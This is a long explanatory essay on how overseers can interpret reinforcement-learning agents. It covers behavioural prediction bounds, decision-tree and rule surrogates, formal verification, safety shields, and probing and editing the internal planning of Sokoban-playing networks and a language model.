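Changing only one part of a situation is hard. Moving an enemy closer to the player may also move it away from a wall or block an exit. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" when it accidentally changes other relevant parts of the situation. The Amidar experiment has a related weakness, because a nearly finished board with a score of zero would never occur in normal play. The agent may have played worse because the picture was unfamiliar, even if it didn't normally use the score to choose its route.

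These experiments also don't involve examining the inside of the network. They show that agent B's choice depends on the pill, but not how the network detects the pill or turns that information into an action. Researchers can investigate those steps by changing the network's internal activity.

### How much watching alone can predict

Sometimes nobody can experiment on the agent before it enters a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer could then predict from past behaviour. The paper makes three main assumptions. The first is that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises its expected utility according to that model. The second, which the paper calls grounding, is that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.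 The third is that the observer can see the utility that the agent is maximising.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient has a good outcome and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 if the patient has a certain level of blood pressure. Z was 1 for 40% of patients during training. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The observer knows these probabilities from training:

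| Treatment | Z = 1 and a good outcome | Z = 1 and a bad outcome | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

Treatment 1 looks clearly better when Z is 1. But the 60% of patients who had Z = 0 may differ in other ways, and the data do not show how they would respond with Z fixed at 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is therefore

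P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) − [P₀(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P(Z = 0)] = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4,

where the subscript gives the treatment. In the opposite case, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 succeeds only in the 20% already seen, so the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI's own model could put the advantage anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues proved that the bound is exact for this kind of intervention. An observer can rule out a decision if the lowest possible advantage of some alternative is above zero. Otherwise, there is always a model that fits the training behaviour and under which the AI would prefer that decision. Suppose Z had been 1 for 90% of patients, and treatment 1 had worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half of them. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, so the observer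 could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

The prediction is weaker the rarer the new situation was in training. If Z had almost never been 1, the advantage could have been nearly anything from −1 to 1. Someone who had watched the T-maze agents only in matched mazes would likewise have little basis for predicting what they would do when the pill moved. Bellot and colleagues proved that if the AI learns that something has changed but nobody knows how it has changed, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

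They also relaxed their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be off by a total variation distance of 0.1, the lowest possible advantages fall from −0.4 to about −0.55 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to about −0.88 for treatment 0. If the AI is maximising something that only resembles the recorded outcome, the bounds are wider, and if the resemblance is unknown, there are no bounds. More data from other environments can narrow the bounds, and so can knowledge of the causal structure, for example that no hidden factor links blood pressure with the outcome once some measured variable is taken into account.

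The theorems apply to an overseer who can only watch the agent, so they matter most when no simulator is good enough to test it in the new situation, as may be true of new patients. Even then, a positive bound is guaranteed to hold only for agents that maximise expected utility, and the researchers offer no test of whether a particular trained network does.

### Explaining the agent or the game

A causal model can also supply explanations in words. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues built one for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. Their action influence model is a graph of how the variables affect one another, with each arrow labelled with an action. A person draws the graph, and the system then uses records from the agent's replay buffer to fit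 an equation for each variable and action.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The system follows the arrows from each option to the variables that produce reward, which are destroyed enemy units and buildings. It then uses the equations to calculate the conditions under which barracks would be the best choice, and reports how they differ from the present. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three. Its explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

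The equations predict what actions do to the game, although this explanation sounds as if it gives the agent's reasons. Madumal and colleagues write that their models "approximate the causal model of the environment relative to actions taken by an agent". The equations depend on the records the agent collects, but they don't include its policy. An agent that built depots on a fixed schedule, without looking at the game, could receive the same explanation.

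To connect the model with the agent, Madumal and colleagues assume that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy and will take the action with the biggest impact. They use the equations to find that action, then check how often the agent takes it. The predictions were 94.7% accurate in StarCraft with the simplest type of equation. In four of the five other tasks, the best results were between 69.7% and 86.0%. The best result in the fifth was 56.9%, for a walking robot whose continuous actions the model can't handle properly.

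The paper doesn't compare the high StarCraft figure with a simple guess, such as always naming the agent's most common action. If the agent built supply depots 90% of the time, that guess would score 90%. The task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the best result was 86.0%, has only two actions, so random guessing would score 50%. Even high accuracy would show only that the model summarises the agent's behaviour well, as "go to the pill" did for agent A in the matched mazes.

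The explanation makes a prediction that researchers could test on the agent. If having too few depots stops the agent from building barracks, it should build barracks when it already has three depots. Researchers could load the same moment of the game, add two depots, change nothing else and let the agent choose. If it built another depot, the explanation would be wrong about this agent, though it would still be a reasonable account of how to play StarCraft.

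## Rules rewritten as decision trees, programs and sentences

A surrogate copies the agent itself, unlike the StarCraft model. DRL-Monitor copies the agent's Q-values, but most surrogates copy its actions, and many of these are decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which names an action. A tree's size is its total number of questions and leaves, which are called nodes.

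### How VIPER grows a tree

The obvious way to train a tree is to record the network playing and fit the tree to the recorded states and actions. But the tree will make mistakes that the network doesn't make, and these lead to states that the recordings don't contain. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER:

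1. Let the network play several games and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a training set from the dataset, choosing states in proportion to a weight.
4. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm.
5. Let the new tree play, record the states it visits, and return to step 2.

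For Atari Pong, they ran 80 rounds of 10 games. VIPER then keeps the tree that does best in validation.

The weights reflect the cost of a mistake. If the tree π takes the action π(s) in state s, its loss is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)),

where V(s) is the value of following the network from s, and Q(s, π(s)) is the value of taking the tree's action once and following the network afterwards. Bastani and colleagues proved that the average loss over the states the tree visits, multiplied by the number of steps in a game, equals the reward that the tree gives up compared with the network. This is exact for true values, whereas in practice VIPER has only the network's estimates.

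CART treats all mistakes as equally bad, so VIPER builds the cost into the sampling instead. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

the cost of the worst action available there. In the small maze, the weights are 6.92 at D, 7.24 at A, 7.60 at B and 8.00 at C, so weighting would change little. It matters more in games where a few moments decide the result. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar algorithm that ignored the cost of mistakes needed 7,967.

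The weight can overstate how much a mistake matters. If three actions are worth 20, 19.9 and 0, the state has a weight of 20, although choosing the second-best action instead of the best reduces the value by only 0.1.

### Agreement, reward and mechanism

Suppose an agent starts at the right-hand end of a corridor of 100 squares and can go left or down. Each move costs 1 point. In the first 99 squares, going down hits a wall and wastes the move. In the last square, going down reaches a goal worth 200 points, while going left leads into a pit that ends the game and earns nothing. The network goes left 99 times and then down, scoring 101 points.

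A tree with a single leaf, "go left", chooses the same action as the network in 99% of these states, but an agent following it falls into the pit every time and scores −99. VIPER gives each of the first 99 squares a weight of 1 and the last square a weight of 200, so the last square makes up about 67% of the training set instead of 1%. The one-leaf tree would be wrong on two thirds of its examples, so CART would add a question to identify the last square.

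Conversely, a policy can earn nearly as much reward as the best policy while disagreeing with it almost everywhere. Bastani and colleagues analysed a similar corridor with a slightly smaller prize at the opposite end, where one such policy always walked towards the smaller prize.

An overseer told that a surrogate "matches" an agent should ask whether it matches the agent's actions, reward or mechanism. Agreement on actions is the usual measure of fidelity, and it depends heavily on which states the researchers test. In *ReShap* (2026), which compares three kinds of surrogate on Atari games and other tasks, one agent's recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner contained only a single action. A surrogate that always predicted that action would have perfect fidelity on those recordings without explaining why the agent chose it.

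Reward and agreement also diverged when researchers tested explanations written as sentences. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, recorded about 10,000 steps of an agent's behaviour and converted each measurement into a level, such as "low" or "high". For each action, their program grouped the states in which the agent took it, found the conditions shared within each group, and used a template to turn them into a sentence. For an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas, one sentence lists the levels of interference, signal quality and throughput at which the agent tilts an antenna up. A language model translates the user's question into a database query but doesn't write the explanation, because the models the researchers tried left out some of the data.

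Terra and colleagues then converted the sentences back into rules that could run the antennas. If the same condition appeared under two actions, the rules selected the action the agent had taken more often in that condition. If no condition applied, the rules used the nearest one.

| Controller | Agreement with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from an earlier method, two levels per measurement | 72.0% | 10.54 |
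| New method, two levels, adjusted to reduce conflicts | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| New method, six levels, no adjustment | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| The agent itself | – | 11.08 |

The rules that agreed least with the agent earned the most reward. The differences in reward are small, and the comparison doesn't include a controller that leaves the antennas alone, so it's hard to tell how much skill the task requires. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, rules with two levels per measurement agreed with the agent at a similar rate, 73.2% on average, but earned only 17.4% of the highest reward for the task.

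A surrogate can score higher than the agent it imitates. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree extracted from a Moon-landing agent averaged 233 points, compared with the agent's 149, so the tree can't have been flying in the same way. Outside reinforcement learning, *Faithful to What?* (2025) found simple linear models that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network. Some did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

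Neither measure shows how a network chooses its actions. The Pong network that Bastani and colleagues used takes in images, while their tree receives the ball's position and speed as numbers. Because only the network has to locate the ball, the tree would not describe the network's internal steps even if the two agreed in every state.

### What a proof about a tree covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. If the physics of the game is also simple, the tree and the game together form a set of linear equations and inequalities that a program can search for failures.

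They did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a single ball in play. The network and a 31-node tree extracted from it both got the maximum score in tests. The researchers then used Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, to search for a way the tree could lose. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

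They tried two repairs. One added a question to the tree that leads to a safer action in that situation, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. Z3 found no way to lose with either repair, which proves that the repaired system never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, moving down at a speed within a stated range. Each check took less than five seconds. The result is impressive because the ordinary tests had missed the fault.

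The network did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it has others. An overseer who keeps the network as the controller therefore can't rely on the proof, which is about the tree. For the proof to apply to the network, someone would have to show that the network acts as the tree does in every state the proof covers. That would mean verifying the network, the difficult task the tree was meant to avoid.

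Bastani and colleagues use the tree in place of the network, so the proof covers the controller that is actually running. The tree is also no longer an approximate explanation, because its questions are the steps that produce the action. The same few lines therefore give the rule as behaviour, as summary and as mechanism. This is a good solution if the tree performs well enough, but the overseer still has to check what the proof assumes.

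For the pole on a cart, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps of a 200-step game. They also wanted to prove that the system settles into balance, but it didn't under either the network or its tree. So they trained another tree on a classical controller designed for stability, and the proof covers that tree only near the balanced position. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they checked only how far the inputs could change at five randomly chosen states before the tree's action changed. The check took about three seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

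### The cost of replacing the network

In simple tasks, a decision tree may earn almost as much reward as the agent's original rules. Simulated robots are harder because the agent must choose how much force to apply, and each leaf of an ordinary tree gives only one fixed amount.

In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) replaced the leaves with formulas. They recorded 100 games and fitted one linear formula to all the network's actions. They then used the agent's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to find states where the formula's action had a low value. Their algorithm clusters these states, places a new region at the centre of each cluster and fits a formula there. Every state uses the formula of the nearest centre.

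A low value doesn't always mean the formula chose badly, because every action in that state may have a low value. VIPER's weight avoids this by comparing actions within the same state. Still, using the critic reduced the number of regions to about a third of what random placement needed. In the Moon-landing task, it used 56 regions instead of 152, with slightly less reward.

| Task | Surrogate | Network's reward | Surrogate's reward |
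|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running robot | Bastani and colleagues: tree with 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Two-legged running robot | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*: tree size limited to 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Moon landing | Deproost and colleagues: about 56 regions | 161.8 | 154.8 |
| Two-legged walking robot | Deproost and colleagues: about 117 regions | 313.0 | 226.0 |

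The two studies of the running robot started from different networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tree size. But the large tree lost 4% of its network's reward and the small one lost 44%, which suggests that small trees lose much more reward than large ones in this task.

A tree that earns high reward can also have drawbacks that the reward doesn't measure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project by Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), trained a tree of at most seven levels to balance a pendulum. Like the network, the tree succeeded in all 50 tests. But the network applied smooth, varying forces, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, which could wear out a real motor. The paper's figures warrant some caution because the reported swings of about 0.5 radians each way exceed its failure limit of 0.209.

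### How much of a surrogate a person can read

Some of Deproost and colleagues' formulas are easy to interpret. In one run on the mountain car, the whole policy consisted of three regions. In the region around the bottom of the valley, the force is

−1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left. If it is already moving right at 0.02, the force is 0.29, which pushes it right. The car backs up the left-hand slope and then accelerates towards the goal on the right.

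The walking robot has 24 input variables, so its 117 formulas contain about 2,800 coefficients for each component of the action. To know which formula applies, an overseer also has to work out which of the 117 centres is nearest to the current input in 24 dimensions. The paper concedes that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

A large decision tree makes it easier for an overseer to trace one decision than to understand the whole policy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees of depth 15, with about 1,800 questions for each agent. Tracing a single decision takes at most 15 questions, so the paper reasonably calls the trees an "audit trail". But to find every situation in which an agent might turn left, the overseer would have to examine every leaf that outputs "left" and the path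 to it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about VIPER, whose deep trees always provide the rules behind an action but are too large for a person to work through unaided.

Small trees are easier to read but may leave out more of the agent's behaviour. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a 199-node tree from an agent that switches connections in a power grid. The tree agreed with the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, so a person who used it to predict the agent would be wrong roughly one time in five. Agreement rose to 99.9% on a looser measure that accepts a match among the top three actions. Neither figure shows whether the disagreements happen in harmless states or in ones like the end of the corridor.

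More nodes don't guarantee a better copy. Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 trees. It had 190,628 nodes in total and agreed with the agent only 63.3% of the time. They suspect this is because they drew the training labels at random from the agent's action probabilities, and the forest averaged over the conflicting labels.

Size is also an imperfect measure of readability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* notes that people may find a larger tree more readable if its questions use familiar quantities. Questions that combine several variables can make a tree shorter, but Deproost and colleagues point out that they are harder to read than simple comparisons.

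A decision tree doesn't show where an action leads. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) proposes a graph that does. It groups states in which the agent takes the same action and expects similar rewards, and gives the probability of moving from one group to another. An overseer can use the graph to look for loops or predict a sequence of actions, but states in the same group may share an action and similar expected rewards for quite different reasons.

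### Rules as logic programs

A logic program consists of separate rules, each with an action and the conditions for taking it. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, used a system called ILASP to search for a short set of rules that accounts for an agent's recorded actions. In one task, two agents carry shelves around a simulated warehouse. One learned rule is to go forward when carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north.

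This is much easier to read than a tree with 1,800 questions, but it covers much less of the behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measure an action's activation rate, which is how often the rules also called for the action when the agent took it. For the full set of rules in the warehouse, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so most of the trained agents' moves did not follow from the rules.

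The activation rate also doesn't penalise a rule for applying too often. The rule "always go forward" would score 100%, because it would apply every time the agent went forward. An overseer would also need to know how often the rules call for an action that the agent doesn't take.

Veronese and colleagues separately measure how much two sets of rules differ in form and in the actions they call for. In the small maze, "go right at A; go right at B" and "go right along the top row, except at the end" have no conditions in common but always call for the same action, like Quine's two grammars. In a driving task, the actions the rules called for settled more steadily during training than their wording did. An overseer comparing rules from two stages of training shouldn't assume that new wording means new behaviour.

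The rules are also limited to features that researchers choose in advance, such as the direction and distance of a shelf. If the agent relied on something else, ILASP could express its behaviour only through chosen features that happened to correlate with it, as the floor correlated with the pill's position in the T-shaped maze.

### Trees that explain a safety constraint

A guarantee can cover an agent without a tree replacing its network if a separate program blocks unsafe actions. This program, called a shield, needs a model of the environment and a definition of what counts as unsafe. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of an action as

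risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1),

where h is the number of steps considered, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the last term is the risk that remains if the agent then acts as safely as possible. Suppose a step across a frozen lake has a 5% chance of ending in a hole and otherwise leads to a square with a remaining risk of 0.03. Its risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785. The shield in Rieder and colleagues' lake experiment would block it, because their limit is 0.075.

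A shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions. Rieder and colleagues represent it with a top-level tree that classifies how dangerous a state is, and smaller trees that show which actions the shield allows. If an overseer asks why the shield blocked an action, the system displays likely sequences of events that end in an accident. For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree representing it had 555 nodes. In the two-level version, the top-level tree had 57 nodes and the smaller trees averaged 45.

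These trees are exact, unlike an imitation of a neural network, because the algorithm keeps adding questions until they classify every state in the model correctly. The guarantee applies whichever network controls the car, since the shield checks each action before the car takes it. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the environment, and when every action exceeds the risk limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

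Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and have not yet tested the trees with users. The trees also explain only the shield's decisions. They can show an overseer why the shield blocks acceleration, but if braking and changing lanes are both safe, they don't show why the network chose to brake.

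## Finding the rule inside the network

To find out why a network brakes when changing lanes would be just as safe, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between receiving its input and choosing an action. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

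These agents use a network design called DRC, which has three layers. Each layer holds a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square. Each of the 32 forms a channel, which is like a map of the board with one value on every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The layers also carry information from one move to the next.

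The agents have no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance, but they behave as if they look ahead, and they solve more puzzles when researchers make them stand still for a few steps first. A large stock of good habits might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore call it planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

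### Reading future moves from internal activity

A probe is a small model trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues trained two probes to make a prediction for each square. One predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct answers by recording what the agent went on to do.

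For each answer k, the probe calculates

score(k) = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers at that position and wₖ is a list of 32 weights. It gives the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, the probe can't work out a route for itself, so the information has to be present in the activity already.

Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe that always output "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For "left", for example, it combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels "left". The table shows the average of the scores for the five answers.

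| What the probe reads | Agent's future steps | Future box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Nine squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One position in the second layer | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Nine positions in the second layer | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Reading nine positions in the network instead of one helps very little, so most of the information about a square is at the matching position.

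The raw board is a fairly weak comparison, because planning a route takes more than adding up weighted inputs. An untrained network of the same design would be a stronger comparison, since it also combines information from different squares. Bush and colleagues have similar evidence from retraining the probes on copies of the agent saved during training. The scores rose as training went on, so the network's design alone doesn't account for them.

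They also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes that read an entire layer predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes that read the board. This is evidence against the network storing a list that a linear probe could read, though it might store one in a more complicated form.

### Watching a route form

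Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board at each tick and saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one example, the first route took a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers added a wall across a route, the arrows changed to go around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed only in some cases.

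These are selected examples, but two larger tests support them. In 1,000 games, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the arrows then predicted its later moves better. The second test used puzzles with a target at the mouth of a corridor and a box beside it. Pushing the box straight onto that target blocks the corridor and makes the puzzle impossible, because there is another box at the far end. If a route has to grow backwards along the corridor before it affects the first move, longer corridors should require more time. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed to stand still for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps respectively to solve at least half the puzzles, a pattern that a stock of habits would not obviously produce.

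### Writing a different route into the network

So far, the arrows could still be a by-product that has no effect on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the activity itself:

new g = old g + wₖ.

Adding the probe's weights for "never" at a position should make the network treat that square as one the agent will not use. The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

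| Layer edited | Agent takes long route: probe weights | Random weights | Box takes long route: probe weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights did surprisingly well at rerouting the agent. Their results varied so much that, in the third layer, at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the puzzles. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it. In line with this, success fell sharply when the researchers edited only the long route. The third-layer edits that rerouted boxes are better evidence, because random weights almost never rerouted boxes there.

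The 200 puzzles of each type were reflections and rotations of 25 designs, so they are less varied than the number suggests.

Another set of edits improved the agent's play. Without edits or extra time, the agent solved none of 200 corridor puzzles. It solved some of them when Bush and colleagues added an arrow that marked the agent as stepping into the corridor, or one that marked the box as moving out of the way. Which edit worked better depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent was highly successful, while the arrow for the box did no better than random weights.

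### How the parameters build a route

The probes show what the activity represents, but not how the network calculates it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of that calculation in another network of the same design. They found that single channels, which they call path channels, already act as maps of future moves, so they didn't need probes. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

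The researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover the moves after that. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, while letting the network recalculate those channels' values from the current picture. Doing this to all the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

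They also edited channels to try to make the agent choose a different next move:

| What they edited | Agent's move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Probe weights for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe weights for the agent | 20.7% |

The 99.7% figure is the least informative about planning. Those channels come just before the output, so editing them changes the decision after the network has made it. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the figure for the agent's path channels is low because the test included moves when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

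The path channels made it possible to study the parameters that connect them. A kernel is a small grid of parameters that calculates a position's new value from the values at and around it, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network does the following:

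1. Kernels that respond to the picture raise the "push right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
2. Plan extension kernels spread this activity along the row. One raises the value at square 2 because square 1 is active, and another raises the value at square 3 because square 4 is active. The two pieces now meet.
3. The same kernels would also spread the activity onto the target square. Negative signals from the target cancel this, and walls stop a route in a similar way.

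Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their parameters are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

If two routes start from the same box, the channels for the two directions reduce each other's values. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.60 and "right" 0.55, and each loses half the other's value on every pass. After one pass the values are 0.325 and 0.25, after two they are 0.20 and about 0.09, and after three "right" has fallen below zero. The real calculation is more complicated, but a small lead grows in the same way. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

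When a route runs into a wall, the network has to remove it. The wall produces a negative value, which the extension kernels spread back along the route until an alternative can take over. In one puzzle, the researchers made the value at the wall positive, and the network marked a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit on moments from 512 puzzles. It kept the neighbouring part of the route active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term channels. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

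### Shortest route or first route

Anyone watching this agent would probably say that it prefers short routes, which is a reasonable summary of its normal play. Taufeeque and colleagues used what they had learned about the kernels to find an exception. They wrote two unfinished routes into the network's activity, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one.

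The network therefore seems to select the route that connects first, and to use the strength of the activity to decide close cases. Routes grow by a limited number of squares per tick, so a short route usually connects first. No board would normally put the network in the state the researchers created. Someone who studied only the agent's moves would therefore have had little reason to distinguish this rule from one that selects the shortest route.

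Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where the activity faded before a route was complete. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the network solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. The paper is inconsistent about the multiplier. Its main text gives 1.4 for this success, but an appendix shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. The network's usual output stage also can't handle large boards, so the researchers had to replace it with a small probe that matched its output 77.9% of the time.

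### What remains unexplained in the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 of the channels, and they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why a small, apparently irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes which route it takes.

Some of the channel labels are less certain than others. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.66 for the box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine several directions, not far above the 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their method was simple. The figures also suggest that some unlabelled channels carry information about future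 moves.

Their account also leaves out a part of the network's memory that they judged unimportant for most puzzles. Replacing that part's contents with average values at the start of each move still reduced performance by about 21%.

Four more networks of the same design, each trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, so the main mechanism doesn't appear to be an accident of one training run. Networks of other designs might not develop it. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

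### A prediction error inside a language model

The Sokoban studies began with future moves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) instead began with a correlation with Q-values, much like the one found for snapshot weights, and then tested whether it mattered. They studied Llama 3 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, trained to predict the next piece of text. The model's parameters stayed fixed during the experiments, but it could improve at a task by using the earlier choices and rewards in its prompt.

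In one task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again to receive a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, and its choices in the first seven rounds were random. A Q-learning formula that included future rewards fitted the model's choices better than one that included only immediate rewards, and much better than a formula based on repeating past choices.

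Q-learning relies on the temporal difference error, which is how far a new estimate differs from the old one:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The half-trained maze network's estimate for going right at B was 10 and its training target was 17, so the error was 7. Demircan and colleagues looked for a similar quantity inside the language model.

The model represents each piece of text with 8,192 numbers at every stage of processing, and each number may contribute to many concepts. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild these numbers from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared the features with the errors calculated by the Q-learning formula. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Because they picked it from many features across 80 stages, some of that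 agreement could be due to chance.

Disabling the feature is a better test. When the researchers set it to zero before each choice, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Disabling the feature at the same stage that was least correlated with the error did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid. Its predictions became much worse when the researchers disabled four features whose correlations with the error were at least 0.75. Disabling the least correlated features from the same stages had very little effect.

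This is good evidence that the model uses these features. The control would be more convincing if the comparison features had been about as active as the ones under study, since disabling a feature that is almost always zero changes nothing, regardless of what the feature represents. The results also don't show how the model calculates the error or uses it to update a value. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders work only for the tasks they were trained on, and that they have no circuit-level account of these steps. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers can trace a path from the picture through particular kernels to the next move.

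### What a probe or an edit can get wrong

A successful probe may find information that the network doesn't use. In one of Demircan and colleagues' tasks, the language model read a sequence of words generated by moving around a hidden set of linked points. Linear probes could identify which points connected one cluster to another, although the model didn't need that information to predict the next word.

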